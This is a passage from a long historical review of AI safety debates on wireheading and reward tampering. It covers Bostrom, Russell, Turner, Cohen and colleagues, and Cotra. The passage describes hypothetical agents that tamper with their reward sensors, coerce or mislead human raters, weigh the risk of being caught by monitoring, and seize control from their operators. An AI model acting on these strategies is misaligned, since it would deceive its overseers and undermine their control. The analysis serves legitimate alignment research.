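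The analysis also assumes that the reward function cannot affect the world directly. An agent whose rivals could read its reward function might change that function to convince them it would cooperate, much as Shulman's machine adopted a desire for revenge to deter an attack. The function must score states of the world rather than its own future settings. For the agent that anticipates changes, the function must also reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it just to learn from the user's reaction.

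Everitt and Hutter also analyse agents that, like Dewey's, try to learn the intended reward function from information the user provides. Under similar assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence that information is to make it more informative. This is usually desirable, but it could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force. The designers must also specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, and the agent cannot check this specification because it never observes the intended reward.

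Another version follows the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The agent then cannot benefit from manipulating the user, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

None of these methods stops an agent from giving the reward function false information, so Everitt and Hutter suggest combining current-RF optimization with Hibbard's approach. Under their assumptions, the combined agent would have no reason to tamper with either the reward function or its inputs. It could still exploit a badly chosen reward function, as the boat in CoastRunners did. Everitt and Hutter leave the work of turning these designs into practical algorithms and testing them where tampering is possible to later research.

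### Which agents the forecast covered

Writers in this period predicted wireheading for agents with particular objectives and identified what would have to change to remove the incentive. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which cites both Dewey and Hibbard, says in a footnote that a reinforcement learning agent whose only goal is to maximise expected reward may wirehead. It adds that such an agent may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its hardware. The paper's own argument is about a different design, in which the utility function values states of affairs. In this paper at least, the advanced AI the writers were concerned about was not the kind they thought might wirehead.

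The condition was realistic, however. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter called reinforcement learning the most promising framework then available for controlling generally intelligent agents, but said wireheading made it unsuitable. Everitt and colleagues hoped their results would offer guidance because many general AI systems used reinforcement learning. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), Everitt and Hutter reviewed the sources of misalignment in such agents and suggested a way to remove each type. They did expect trouble if developers scaled up reward maximisers without changing the objective.

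These papers do not establish that training with reward produces a reward maximiser. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and Hutter use "RL agent" to mean any agent that optimises a reward signal. They model agents that learn during deployment, expect many of the results to carry over in some form to systems trained beforehand, and leave the details for later. They also consider only whether the training objective is right, not whether a trained system might pursue a different one. If engineers train a robot with reward and it simply looks for cans, it is not an RL agent by their definition, and their analysis does not predict that it would press the button.

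## Wireheading in surveys, books and research agendas, 2012 to 2019

Researchers who studied idealised agents predicted that an agent would wirehead if it maximised a reward signal. Most people came across the idea in surveys, popular books and lists of research problems, which had less room for conditions. Several of these works left out the condition about reward, so wireheading sounded certain in some accounts and impossible in others.

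### A consensus that machines would refuse

Yampolskiy submitted his survey to a journal in April 2013, and it appeared the following year. He concluded that wireheading was still an unsolved problem for rational self-improving machines above a certain capacity, "despite opinion of many that such machines will choose not to wirehead". Citing the writer Tim Tyler, he described this opinion as a recent consensus that agents able to predict the consequences of modifying themselves will avoid wireheading.

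This is awkward for the common account of what the classical writers predicted. Yampolskiy had read most of them and disagreed with the consensus, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. He was describing a small circle, though. Besides Tyler, he names only Omohundro, Hibbard, Dewey and Yudkowsky as experts who thought such machines safe. Elsewhere he cites Yudkowsky, and others from the same literature, for the opposite behaviour:

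| Writer | Machine or person | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | A chess machine that values games won | Works to prevent wireheading |
| Hibbard | An agent whose goals refer to its model of the world | Does not delude itself |
| Dewey | An agent with a utility function over its whole history | Leaves its utility function and sensors alone |
| Yudkowsky | Gandhi, offered a pill that would make him want to kill | Refuses the pill |
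| Yudkowsky | A machine that maximises expected reward | May kill people to protect its reward channel |
| Hutter | A machine that gets its reward from people | May manipulate them |
| Ring and Orseau | A reinforcement-learning agent | Uses the delusion box |

Yudkowsky appears twice because he was writing about different goals. The last three machines pursue reward, and the others have some other aim. Hibbard made the same distinction in a note he wrote the month Yampolskiy submitted the survey. He wrote that reinforcement learners will choose to wirehead, while other agents have no reward signal to take control of.

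Yampolskiy's wording of the consensus doesn't specify the agent's goal. It implies that any agent that can foresee the results of changing itself will avoid wireheading, but a reward maximiser with perfect foresight would still take control of its reward. He adds that future superintelligent machines will know the difference between a goal and its proxy measure. However, an agent can know the difference and still value the proxy, as Yudkowsky had told Hibbard in their exchange about smiley faces.

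Dewey's argument, too, depends on the design of the utility function. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, Dewey asks whether his agent would tamper with its sensors. He answers that the agent's history would contain evidence of the tampering, so a "properly designed" utility function would no longer rely on those sensors. The can-collecting robot's history would show that it had taped a photograph over its camera, so its utility function would not count the picture. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also had a utility function over its history, but it deceived itself because that function counted the right pictures wherever they came from.

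### Yampolskiy's objections

Yampolskiy's main objection was that no real agent can perfectly foresee the effects of a change. The Gandhi thought experiment assumes that he knows exactly what the pill does, but a real agent that found a pill could only analyse its composition and guess. A machine that judged changes to its reward function correctly 99 per cent of the time would do far better than any animal could, but it would still make mistakes. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions a second, Yampolskiy expected it to go wrong as soon as someone turned it on.

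At that error rate, a machine has about a 37 per cent chance of making 100 such decisions without a mistake, and almost no chance of making 1,000. But very few of its trillions of decisions need to involve its own goals, and a machine that knew its error rate could allow for it. Suppose a rewrite would raise the can robot's haul from 50 to 50.4 cans a shift, but had a 1 per cent chance of reducing it to zero. The expected haul is 49.9 cans, so the robot declines. A botched rewrite could also leave a machine with almost any goal, and there is no particular reason to expect the pursuit of reward, so the objection is a good reason to expect accidents but a weaker reason to expect wireheading.

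Yampolskiy also suggested that an agent that fully understood its own design might realise that its overall aim was to fulfil goals in general, and then swap its goal for an easier one. This is close to what Yudkowsky called the wirehead fallacy in 2001. Yampolskiy does not explain why the agent would judge the swap by anything other than its current goal.

He also had to explain why intelligent people take drugs. He answered that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so for someone without a goal, wireheading is as valid as any other activity. He thought that people with a cause they would never give up, such as Gandhi and Mother Teresa, were nearly immune. If he was right, the human evidence supports the consensus more than it supports his doubts, because the machines in question would have an explicit goal from the start.

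Yampolskiy is blunter about the machines of his own day, writing that "Simple AIs, such as today's reinforcement agents, do wirehead." He gives no example of such an agent. Earlier in the survey he calls examples of wireheading by machines very rare, and both of the examples he gives come from Eurisko, which was not a reinforcement learner. He also writes that a system with a reward button "will quickly learn" to simulate a press of the button or hijack part of its environment to get the same result. He does not mention in either statement how far the system plans or what training has made it value. These statements are among the closest matches in this literature to the prediction that critics now attribute to the whole field, and he presents them as his own views.

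Yampolskiy wrote that Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent uses the delusion box to modify its code, but the box actually changes only what the agent observes. He also considered whether competition would prevent wireheading, since machines that wirehead would stagnate while others improved. He thought this might work for machines up to about human level, but that a superintelligent machine would be more likely to have no rivals and so no such pressure to avoid wireheading.

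### "Some classes of artificial agents"

Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) gave a more careful summary of the formal results in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, which they wrote for readers who had never heard of AIXI. They compared the work to Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation that the laws of physics would allow someone to write an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin. Feynman worked out what the tools would make possible although he could not build them, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard argued that researchers could likewise work out how a type of agent would behave before anyone knew how to build it.

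They wrote that Ring and Orseau had shown that "some classes of artificial agents will wirehead" and that some types would resist. They added that an agent could avoid the problem if it started with some knowledge of its environment and had the kind of model-based utility function Hibbard had proposed.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard also acknowledged that the models were far from real machines. An approximation of AIXI could play Pac-Man and other simple games, but some experts doubted that approximating AIXI was a fruitful path to human-level AI. Muehlhauser and Hibbard thought the models were useful even if nobody ever built an AI from them, much as Butler Lampson's theoretical work in 1973 had alerted computer scientists to the ways a program can leak information.

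Their account of Dewey is looser, and covers more agents than his argument does. According to them, he showed that "in general, AIXI-like agents" will find and modify the parts of their environment that generate their rewards, for example by replacing human users with a more reliable mechanism. But they had just said that more general variants of AIXI maximise a utility function over observations and actions, and an agent of that kind, such as the knowledge-seeking agent, may have no reward to secure.

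They also recall the rats that stopped eating, and write that agents which wirehead "will behave like drug addicts". The comparison suggests an agent that loses interest in the world, whereas Ring and Orseau had argued that a reward maximiser with vulnerable code would devote itself to survival. Bostrom thought the difference important enough to argue directly against the comparison with addicts.

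### Why a contented machine would keep expanding

In the paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He also argued that agents with very different final goals would often pursue the same intermediate ones, because survival, resources and better technology help achieve nearly any goal.

One of these intermediate goals was goal preservation, which Bostrom called "goal-content integrity". For software, he considered it even more fundamental than survival, because a program can copy itself or move to another machine and keep the same goals.

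Bostrom allowed for exceptions to goal preservation, including the ones Omohundro had discussed. An agent might also change its goals because others wanted it to, or because it had a final goal about its own motives, such as becoming compassionate. People do something similar when they decide to have a child whom they do not yet value but expect to love. The argument for goal preservation does not settle whether a machine will wirehead, because a reward maximiser would also preserve its goal. Bostrom did not use the argument to predict that machines would refuse to wirehead.

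He did not discuss wireheading by name, but he considered a machine that might seem to need only some virtual reality and enough computing power to run its mind. He thought it tempting but "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that such a machine would stop acquiring resources. More resources would let it think faster, last longer, keep backups and build defences. Even a machine that cared only about what happened in one small region of space could use the rest of the cosmos to protect that region.

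In a footnote, Bostrom argued that discounting the future would not stop this expansion. A machine that gives very little weight to what a space probe will gather 100 million years from now gives equally little weight to the resources needed to launch the probe at about that time. He allowed for a constant factor, which would include the delay between spending resources on a probe and benefiting from it. For an agent like the variant of AIXI whose rewards lose half their value every second, that delay alone would make even the first probe a waste of effort.

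### Three conditions in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book discusses wireheading in a chapter on how a project that succeeded in building a superintelligence might still end in catastrophe. He lists goals that programmers might choose and describes how a superintelligence could satisfy each one in a way they did not intend, which he calls *perverse instantiation*. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Another, with the goal of avoiding a guilty conscience, deletes the part of itself that produces guilt. The last goal is to maximise the time-discounted future reward signal, which the AI does by short-circuiting the reward pathway and holding the signal at its maximum.

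Bostrom makes the condition explicit by beginning his example with programmers who have made reward the AI's final goal. He adds that the AI has to be intelligent enough to see the shortcut of seizing the reward mechanism, and that it has to have what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead over everyone else to do as it likes. Until then, he writes, the trainers' plan works, because pleasing them is the AI's best way to get reward. After that, seizing the mechanism becomes the best way.

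Bostrom then asks whether this would be a harmless failure, in which the AI maximises its reward and loses interest in everything else, "like a heroin addict". He replies that even an addict acts to secure the next dose. Holding the signal at its maximum may take hardly any of the AI's capacity, and since by assumption the AI values only that signal, it will use the rest to make the signal larger, longer-lasting or safer. It could always add another backup system, or build more computers to look for new dangers if it ran out of known ones. He concludes that wireheading, an apparently self-limiting goal, leads a maximiser with a decisive advantage to expand without limit.

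Ring and Orseau had reached a similar conclusion about an agent that protects its code, though they mentioned that it could hide or negotiate instead of eliminating threats. Bostrom's version is more alarming because his AI has already overcome any opposition.

The same chapter describes a case that the usual condition does not cover, in which an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it gives helpful answers and earns money, but once it is clever enough, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal is about the world, so it has no reason to fake its own readings, but it wireheads the sponsor instead. Tomasik made a related point when he warned that even if AIs never fool themselves into happy thoughts, specifying their goals precisely remains extremely difficult.

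Bostrom described a scheme for controlling an AI through rewards that it could not fake. Its designers would generate secret number sequences before building the AI, and make it value receiving them. They would store the sequences securely, hand them over at a steady rate while the AI cooperated, and destroy them if it tried to seize them. The AI would gain nothing by altering a register, because it would want the real sequences.

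The scheme also discourages long-term plots. The AI gets 99 per cent of its maximum utility from the first number, 99 per cent of what remains from the second, and so on. If it has one unit of utility left to gain, the next number is worth 0.99 and all the later ones together are worth 0.01. Suppose rebelling carries a 2 per cent risk of losing the next number and cooperating carries a 1 per cent risk. Compared with cooperating, rebelling lowers the AI's expected utility from that number by about 0.0099. It can gain at most 0.01 from the later numbers, and it would get most of that by cooperating anyway.

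Bostrom saw several weaknesses in the scheme, including that the AI might not trust its operators to keep rewarding it and that the operators might not be able to tell whether its work was in their interest. But he would hardly have worked out the scheme in such detail if he had thought that every reward-driven agent was bound to wirehead.

### Turner's attack on the summary

Bostrom's wording changes later in the book, where he compares methods of giving an AI values. He explains that a reinforcement learner often learns an evaluation function, such as an estimate of how good each backgammon position is. The agent thereby learns how useful a position is for gaining reward, but it doesn't acquire a new final goal. Its final goal, "insofar as" it has one, is always to maximise future reward. He concludes that wireheading "remains a likely outcome" for any such agent whose model of the world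 is sophisticated enough to suggest it.

The words "insofar as" leave open whether a given agent has a final goal at all. The summary sentence that Turner criticises in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* omits them and states that reinforcement learning methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". This replaces the doubt about the agent's goal with a claim about what engineers usually build. The summary keeps the condition about intelligence, because it describes the tendency to wirehead as appearing when the system becomes more intelligent.

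Turner replies that there is "not a single case" in which anyone has used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. He guesses that the idea goes back to control theorists in the 1950s, who reasonably spoke of minimising cost. Reinforcement learning researchers in the 1990s adopted the habit and spoke of maximising reward, and Bostrom repeated the phrase in 2014. Turner argues that none of them had examined whether trained networks would make decisions based on their own reward.

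Turner also criticises Bostrom's conclusion that reinforcement learning "looks unpromising" as a way to give an AI good values, and thinks Bostrom predicted the opposite of what happened. By 2024, developers were using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare them. Turner calls such methods the best tools then available for aligning AI systems and says GPT-4 as people knew it would not have existed without them.

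Turner says he does not mean to attack Bostrom personally, since pioneering texts are bound to get some things wrong. He blames the idea for thousands of hours he spent proving theorems about power-seeking. He says the strongest argument on the other side is that human brains learn partly by reinforcement, and people often care to some degree about something close to their own reward.

A reviewer on LessWrong answered that Bostrom had meant a system that keeps learning and pursues long-term consequences. The reviewer thought such systems mattered because an AI that was supposed to defend people against other dangerous AIs would probably need both properties, and added that developers had already moved beyond human feedback and were applying reinforcement learning to models' chains of reasoning. The reviewer thought Bostrom would have expected human feedback to succeed, because a system too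 weak to seize anything can safely learn from reward. Another commenter quoted the passage about evaluation functions to show that Bostrom had been thinking of learners that act in the world and estimate future reward, which is different from having people rate a chatbot's answers.

These replies defend Bostrom's scope well, because the usefulness of human feedback for GPT-4 does not test a forecast about machines powerful enough to overrule their trainers. They are a weaker defence of the word "typically". The reviewer concedes that nobody can prove that deep learning converges to the policy with the highest reward, but argues that a network that falls short of it is still unlikely to be safe, just as a rocket with a faulty navigation system does not land on Mars just because it misses the Moon.

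That is a reply to someone who infers safety from the absence of wireheading, but it is not evidence that wireheading will happen. In the same discussion, another commenter described how an AI might avoid wireheading. It could work out that hacking its own memory would bring a high reward, avoid doing so for the same reason people avoid addictive drugs, and so never receive the reward that would have reinforced the habit. The reviewer replied that some equally bad failure would take its place. Even if that is so, Bostrom's sentence would still be wrong about which failure occurs.

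Turner's essay excludes training that deliberately makes an AI agentic and autonomous. A commenter asked about training powerful models for a very long time on the outcomes of varied tasks, until they learned to pursue goals in many circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, writing "You train for agency, you might well get agency", but he still doubted that it would lead to disaster by default.

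### What the book's readers took from it

Many readers met Bostrom's argument through summaries. *Superintelligence 12*, written in December 2014 by the organiser of an online reading group, summarises his chapter on catastrophic failures. It says that an AI that can easily manipulate its own mind "is at risk of 'wireheading'", which on its own applies to any AI with that ability. The rest of the sentence adds Bostrom's condition that the AI has "a goal of maximizing a reward signal", which it might perversely achieve. A hurried reader could easily remember the warning without the condition.

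The summary also leaves out Bostrom's argument that a wireheaded AI would go on acquiring resources. It illustrates resource acquisition instead with an AI that makes ten paperclips and then keeps checking that there really are ten. Wireheading comes across as a fault inside the AI's mind, unconnected to the AI that takes over everything within reach. One commenter wrote that developers either get the design right, so that the AI doesn't wirehead itself or anyone else, or they don't, without much middle ground. By this point wireheading was being treated as something like the default result of any design mistake.

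### Reward hacking as a common name

The idea reached mainstream machine learning in 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper proposed five problems for engineers to study with existing systems, including *reward hacking*. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which may close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more messes to clean if it is rewarded for cleaning up.

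Amodei and his co-authors listed several causes of reward hacking. One was that a physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, so an agent that could act broadly enough might tamper with the device and give itself a high score. They noted that people often called this wireheading. They were especially concerned about cases where a human gives the reward, because the agent would have an incentive to coerce that person. They presented tampering as possible in principle for agents with enough reach, and thought that the simple systems of the time might not have such problems.

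"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" hedges its claims, but it popularised the term "reward hacking" for both specification gaming, such as making messes to clean up, and tampering with the reward mechanism. An example of specification gaming can therefore look like early confirmation of a forecast about tampering.

Turner objects to this inference in his 2024 essay. The boat in CoastRunners went round in circles because training had directly reinforced circling. People who worry that a future AI will optimise its own reward number usually imagine that it will decide to do so without ever having been rewarded for it. He argues that the two have different causes, and that one is not evidence for the other just because they share a name. He suspects that people would worry less about reward hacking if researchers had never called the signal "reward".

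Popular writing went further. The Next Web (2021) describes a kitchen robot that pours fluid down the sink to meet its quota. It calls this wireheading and gives "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as other names for the same glitch. It says reinforcement learning agents "are wired to seek out reward". This repeats Bostrom's summary sentence without the word "typically" and applies the forecast to a robot that has not touched its reward mechanism.

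By 2018, the criticism had widened to reinforcement learning as a whole. Everitt and Hutter reported that year that critics often called it "inherently unsafe and misaligned", with wireheading and delusion boxes among the reasons.

### Russell and the reward from outside the universe

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the most widely used textbook on AI, discussed wireheading for several pages in *Human Compatible* (2019). He asked whether it could happen to AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best Go players. AlphaGo is rewarded for winning, and its model of the world contains only the board. The model does not include the computer AlphaGo runs on or the code that decides who has won. Because the reward comes from outside the world it models, AlphaGo cannot try to interfere with it.

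Russell then imagined a much more intelligent version of the program. It would notice that the board alone does not explain where its opponent's moves come from, and work out that it was running on a machine and that other beings existed. It would learn to communicate with them through patterns of stones, and would persuade them to change its reward signal so that it always registered a win. Russell concluded that a capable enough version of the program will wirehead if its designers built it to maximise its reward signal.

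He proposed separating the signal from the reward itself. The agent should maximise the real reward, which it never observes directly, and treat each signal as information about how much it has earned. Faking the signal would then only deprive the agent of information it needs. Everitt and Hutter had built their value reinforcement learner on the same idea three years earlier, and found that it also needed a constraint on how the agent gathered evidence.

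Russell left out the condition about design when he discussed training by human feedback. If people try to teach an AI to behave well by giving it feedback, he wrote, it will inevitably work out how to control them and force them to give it the highest reward at all times. He regarded this as a logical consequence of how the field defines reinforcement learning. It follows for an agent that has reward as its goal, but whether human feedback produces such an agent is a separate question. Developers were soon using human feedback to train chatbots for millions of people, so the unconditional forecast was also the one that was natural to compare with real systems.

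## The dispute of 2022 over whether trained agents want reward

Russell's forecast about human feedback assumed that an agent trained with reward will want reward. In July 2022, Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this assumption is usually false. He had believed it himself while writing his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, and he thought many authorities and textbooks still stated it with little or no evidence.

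Turner calls a trained agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. The can-collecting robot would be one if it reliably chose to leave the cans and press the leftover test button for points over filling its bin with the counter switched off. The definition concerns choices, so the robot need not represent reward explicitly.

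Turner claimed that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) will not come to value their reward signal as their main goal. He also claimed that a reward function is a different kind of thing from a utility function. He wrote that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it changes the network that receives it, whereas a utility function ranks outcomes.

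### What a reward does to a network

Turner's first example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which triggers *credit assignment*, the process that works out which thoughts and decisions led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. The person may have been thinking that the shop was nearby or that it would be fun to see friends. Credit assignment strengthens these thoughts, neither of which is about reward.

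The mathematics of a simple training method shows what he means. In REINFORCE, one of the algorithms Turner names, the network's weights θ change after each action by:

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave the action it took, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the weights that would make that action more probable. *R* is the reward that followed, and α sets the step size. *R* affects how far the weights move, but the formula does not give the policy any information about *R* or a reason to seek it.

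Suppose the can robot chooses at the start of each shift between collecting cans for 50 points and pressing the button for 1,000. A single weight, the logarithm of the odds of pressing, controls the choice. The robot starts with a one in a million chance of pressing, so over 10,000 shifts the chance that it ever presses is about 1 per cent. If it never presses the button, the 1,000 points never enter the formula, and every shift of collecting cans makes pressing slightly less likely.

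If the robot presses once, and α is 0.01, the probability of pressing rises to about 2 per cent. Another press is then more likely than not within 50 shifts, and after that the robot will press almost every time. In either case, it does not have to know what a reward is. Turner accepted that an AI which hit its reward button while exploring would become more likely to hit it again. He proposed keeping the button away from the AI until it could foresee what pressing would do to it.

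Turner's main example is an AI that puts trash in a trash can. Each time it succeeds, a person presses a button that updates its network. Turner suggests calling the reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" makes people assume that the AI must enjoy it. While the AI is working, its network is probably processing the trash, the can and the movements of its arm, so the update strengthens those computations. Later the AI learns that the button causes updates. Pressing it would make the AI press it more often in future, but its training has given it no reason to want that.

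The argument depends on what the network was computing when the reward arrived. Turner acknowledged that someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may gradually come to care about reward for its own sake. But in 2022 he saw no reason to expect that an AI early in training, putting trash away in a blue room, would think about reward any more than about the blue walls.

That reply works better for a robot that starts out knowing nothing than for a language model, which has read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He wrote in the 2022 essay that he had not yet tried to analyse this case. In his 2025 retrospective, he withdrew the argument that trained systems would not know about reward early enough to seek it, and said he now thought reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022.

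### Selection for reward, or for red objects

Many people find a different argument more persuasive. Training keeps the policies that earn the most reward, so it seems natural that training would eventually produce one that seeks reward.

Turner replied that this argument would prove too much. Natural selection favoured animals that passed on more of their genes, but it did not produce animals whose goal is to pass on genes. Selecting for a property therefore does not guarantee an agent that values it.

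He also pointed out that selection cannot distinguish between things that always occur together. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its world, then training selects equally strongly for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Training likewise could not distinguish between the earlier can-seeker, shine-seeker and points-planner. Turner thought that many other things usually occur together with reward in this way, so he saw no reason to expect agents to end up seeking reward itself rather than one of the others.

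His reply is a strong argument against the claim that selection must produce a reward optimiser. It is weaker evidence that selection won't produce one, because reward, too, is present every time the agent is rewarded. Byrnes made this point, suggesting that an agent might come to want the completed task, the reward or both, and that it was hard to predict which.

### A classical reason for leaving the button alone

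Turner then argued that an intelligent agent would refuse to wirehead even if it could. An AI that cares about putting trash away can foresee that if it presses the button and trains itself to care about updates, it will stop putting trash away. That outcome is bad by its current values, so it doesn't press the button. Turner thought the same would hold for most goals that training might instil.

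This is very close to Yudkowsky's 2001 description of an AI that reacts with alarm to the prospect of its goal system breaking down, and to Omohundro's 2008 account of the chess machine that won't inflate its tally. Turner presented the essay as a correction to earlier thinking about reward, but here he agrees with two of the main classical writers. He differs from them on where the agent's goal comes from. Omohundro expected machines to make their goals explicit as they improved themselves, while Turner described how ordinary training might instil goals about the outside world.

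The argument therefore still applies only to an AI that has already acquired the goal and can foresee what the button will do. In a footnote, Turner quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope, who thought an AI might want control of the button anyway, to prevent anyone from changing its values in a way it wouldn't endorse. Such an AI could refuse to wirehead and still take the button away from its operators.

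Turner offered people as evidence, arguing that most don't wirehead because they have learned to care about things like dogs and so don't want to become what wireheading would make them. But he also guessed, in another footnote, that most people would choose the pleasure of a pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the human equivalent of reward, that would be a reward optimiser's choice. Turner said he did not know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward-learning signals, and he expected intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values around reward. The human evidence is therefore better support for the claim that trained agents do not primarily want reward than for the claim that they do not want it at all.

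Turner made an exception for AIXI, which he wrote "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward function were something like a constant. This agrees with Yudkowsky's 2005 claim and is, if anything, less hedged. Turner dismissed AIXI's practical importance because, as far as he knew, no training method produces agents that become more like AIXI as they improve.

Turner narrowed the essay's scope over time. He had originally written that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022, he said this was not true in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023, he added that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not use a model of the environment to plan. He still expected to reach similar conclusions about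 many methods that do plan.

### Holding a piece of paper in front of the camera

In August 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published the most careful case for the opposite view, "Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward". They imagined a magic box with a screen that shows how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward.

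The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. The *distal* hypothesis is that its reward is the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that its reward is the number the camera sees. Both fit everything the agent has observed so far. It can test them by writing a 1 on paper and holding it in front of the camera. Since the camera controls the reward, the test shows that the proximal hypothesis is right, and the agent now knows how to give itself the maximum reward.

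As with the delusion box, a test that gives up little reward is worth trying even when success is unlikely. If the box usually shows a reward of 0.5 and the agent plans 10,000 steps ahead, success gains it about 5,000, so a test that gives up one step's reward is worthwhile if the probability of success is above 1 in 10,000. Once the test has worked, Cohen and his co-authors expect the agent to use more and more resources to keep anyone from interfering with the camera, until people no longer have enough energy to grow food.

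Their argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of learning more.
- It has no strong built-in bias in favour of the distal hypothesis.
- The test costs little, whichever hypothesis is true.
- An agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
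- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable ones in any contest it is possible to win.

The assumptions about forming hypotheses, achieving almost anything and winning contests restrict the forecast to very capable agents. They are hard to test on present systems but not unreasonable for a machine much more intelligent than people.

Operators could discourage the test by watching the agent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they will catch it and switch it off, the agent loses another 50 points on average by running the test, so it should do so only if it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of at least about 1 per cent. Surveillance helps, but an agent that takes the proximal hypothesis seriously would still run the test. A built-in bias would also have to be very large to have much effect on an agent with such a long horizon.

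The assumption about rational planning matters most for the dispute with Turner. The agent in this model wants reward and is uncertain only about what produces it. Turner's AI has no such uncertainty. It wants trash put away, and information about the button would not change that. A commenter on Cohen's presentation of the argument gave the example of a monk who suspects that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but decides not to try them because he expects that they would change his goals.

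Cohen and his co-authors could correctly reply that the monk is not trying to maximise reward, but that is the commenter's point. Their paper shows what follows if training produces an agent that treats reward as evidence about what it should pursue and plans accordingly, but not that training by trial and error usually produces such an agent.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne called almost all of their assumptions contestable or conceivably avoidable. They also discussed designs that might escape the problem, such as agents that imitate people or plan only over short periods. Turner later left out most of these conditions when he summarised the paper as a very strong version of the view that policies will maximise reward "because that's the point of RL".

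### Training with raters who make mistakes

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described in July 2022 how training might produce a reward-seeker. Her essay about the easiest path to very powerful AI follows an imaginary model called Alex. Its developers first train it to predict and imitate, then use reinforcement learning on a huge variety of tasks, with people rating the results. They are racing other companies and take only fairly basic safety measures. Alex becomes capable enough to understand how its training works and what its raters are like.

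Cotra's argument depends on the raters making mistakes. Suppose Alex does 1,000 tasks, and the honest answer gets the top rating on 950 of them. On the other 50, the raters have a false belief or a blind spot, so a misleading answer scores higher. If each top rating is worth one point and anything else is worth nothing, a policy of always being honest gets 950 points, while working out what the raters will reward, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", gets 1,000.

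The developers may catch and penalise some of the misleading answers. This could teach Alex to be honest, but it could also teach Alex to mislead people only when they won't notice. Once Alex is widely deployed and can act faster than people can check, the same policy might lead it to take control of the process that produces its ratings.

Cotra's argument is better than the simple appeal to selection. In Turner's example, reward and the red goal always coincide, so training cannot favour one over the other. In Cotra's scenario, reward and the task conflict repeatedly during training, and each time the policy that pursues reward at the expense of the task scores higher.

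Rewarding 50 misleading answers would not necessarily produce a general desire for reward, because each mistake might reinforce a separate habit, such as flattering one kind of rater or hiding one kind of error. But Turner himself gave a reason to expect something more general. He noted that if an AI learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, its maze-solving machinery helps with only one task, while both tasks could reinforce any tendency to think about reward. He added that reward was only one of the possible values that would lead to the same decisions.

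Alex might also want the raters' approval and have no interest in the number that records it. The two motives would produce the same behaviour until Alex could enter the number directly. Cotra did not claim to know which motive training would produce. She argued that Alex would probably have reason to take control even if it was not trying to maximise reward, because almost any ambitious goal would be easier to achieve if people could not stop Alex. Her conclusion depended on developers taking no specific countermeasures.

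Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked whether Turner's essay implied any specific disagreement with Cotra's scenario. Turner replied that he had considered looking for some in her post, but had decided to present a different way of thinking without listing other people's mistakes. Ngo also thought Turner was too quick to treat reward-focused thoughts as unlikely. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent policy will know about machine learning and its own training, so it will have the concept of reward. If it often finds reward useful for getting other things, it might come to value reward for its own sake, as people sometimes do with money.

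Money is only an illustration. Ngo's own reason was that the line between valuing something as a means and valuing it for its own sake is not very clear in people.

### Agents that plan

Several critics thought Turner had chosen the wrong kind of learning, because a planner, unlike a model-free learner, can work out what the button does without pressing it.

The pseudonymous writer gwern pressed this objection in 2024, when Turner repeated his case and dismissed 1990s researchers' talk of maximising reward. According to gwern, many researchers in 1992 were already discussing model-based reinforcement learning, or using model-free methods as a foundation for it. He also said OpenAI had moved from small model-free networks to model-based learning with language models. If he is right, the early researchers had planning agents in mind, and their talk of maximising reward was less careless than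 Turner suggested.

Whether a planner seeks reward still depends on how it scores its plans. Suppose the robot's model predicts 50 points for collecting cans and 1,000 for pressing the button. If the robot adds up predicted rewards, it presses the button. But it might instead score plans with a learned evaluation, trained only on shifts in which its bin filled up. This evaluation could give pressing the button a score of 5 because the bin stays empty. The robot would then collect cans, even though its model predicts that the button will work.

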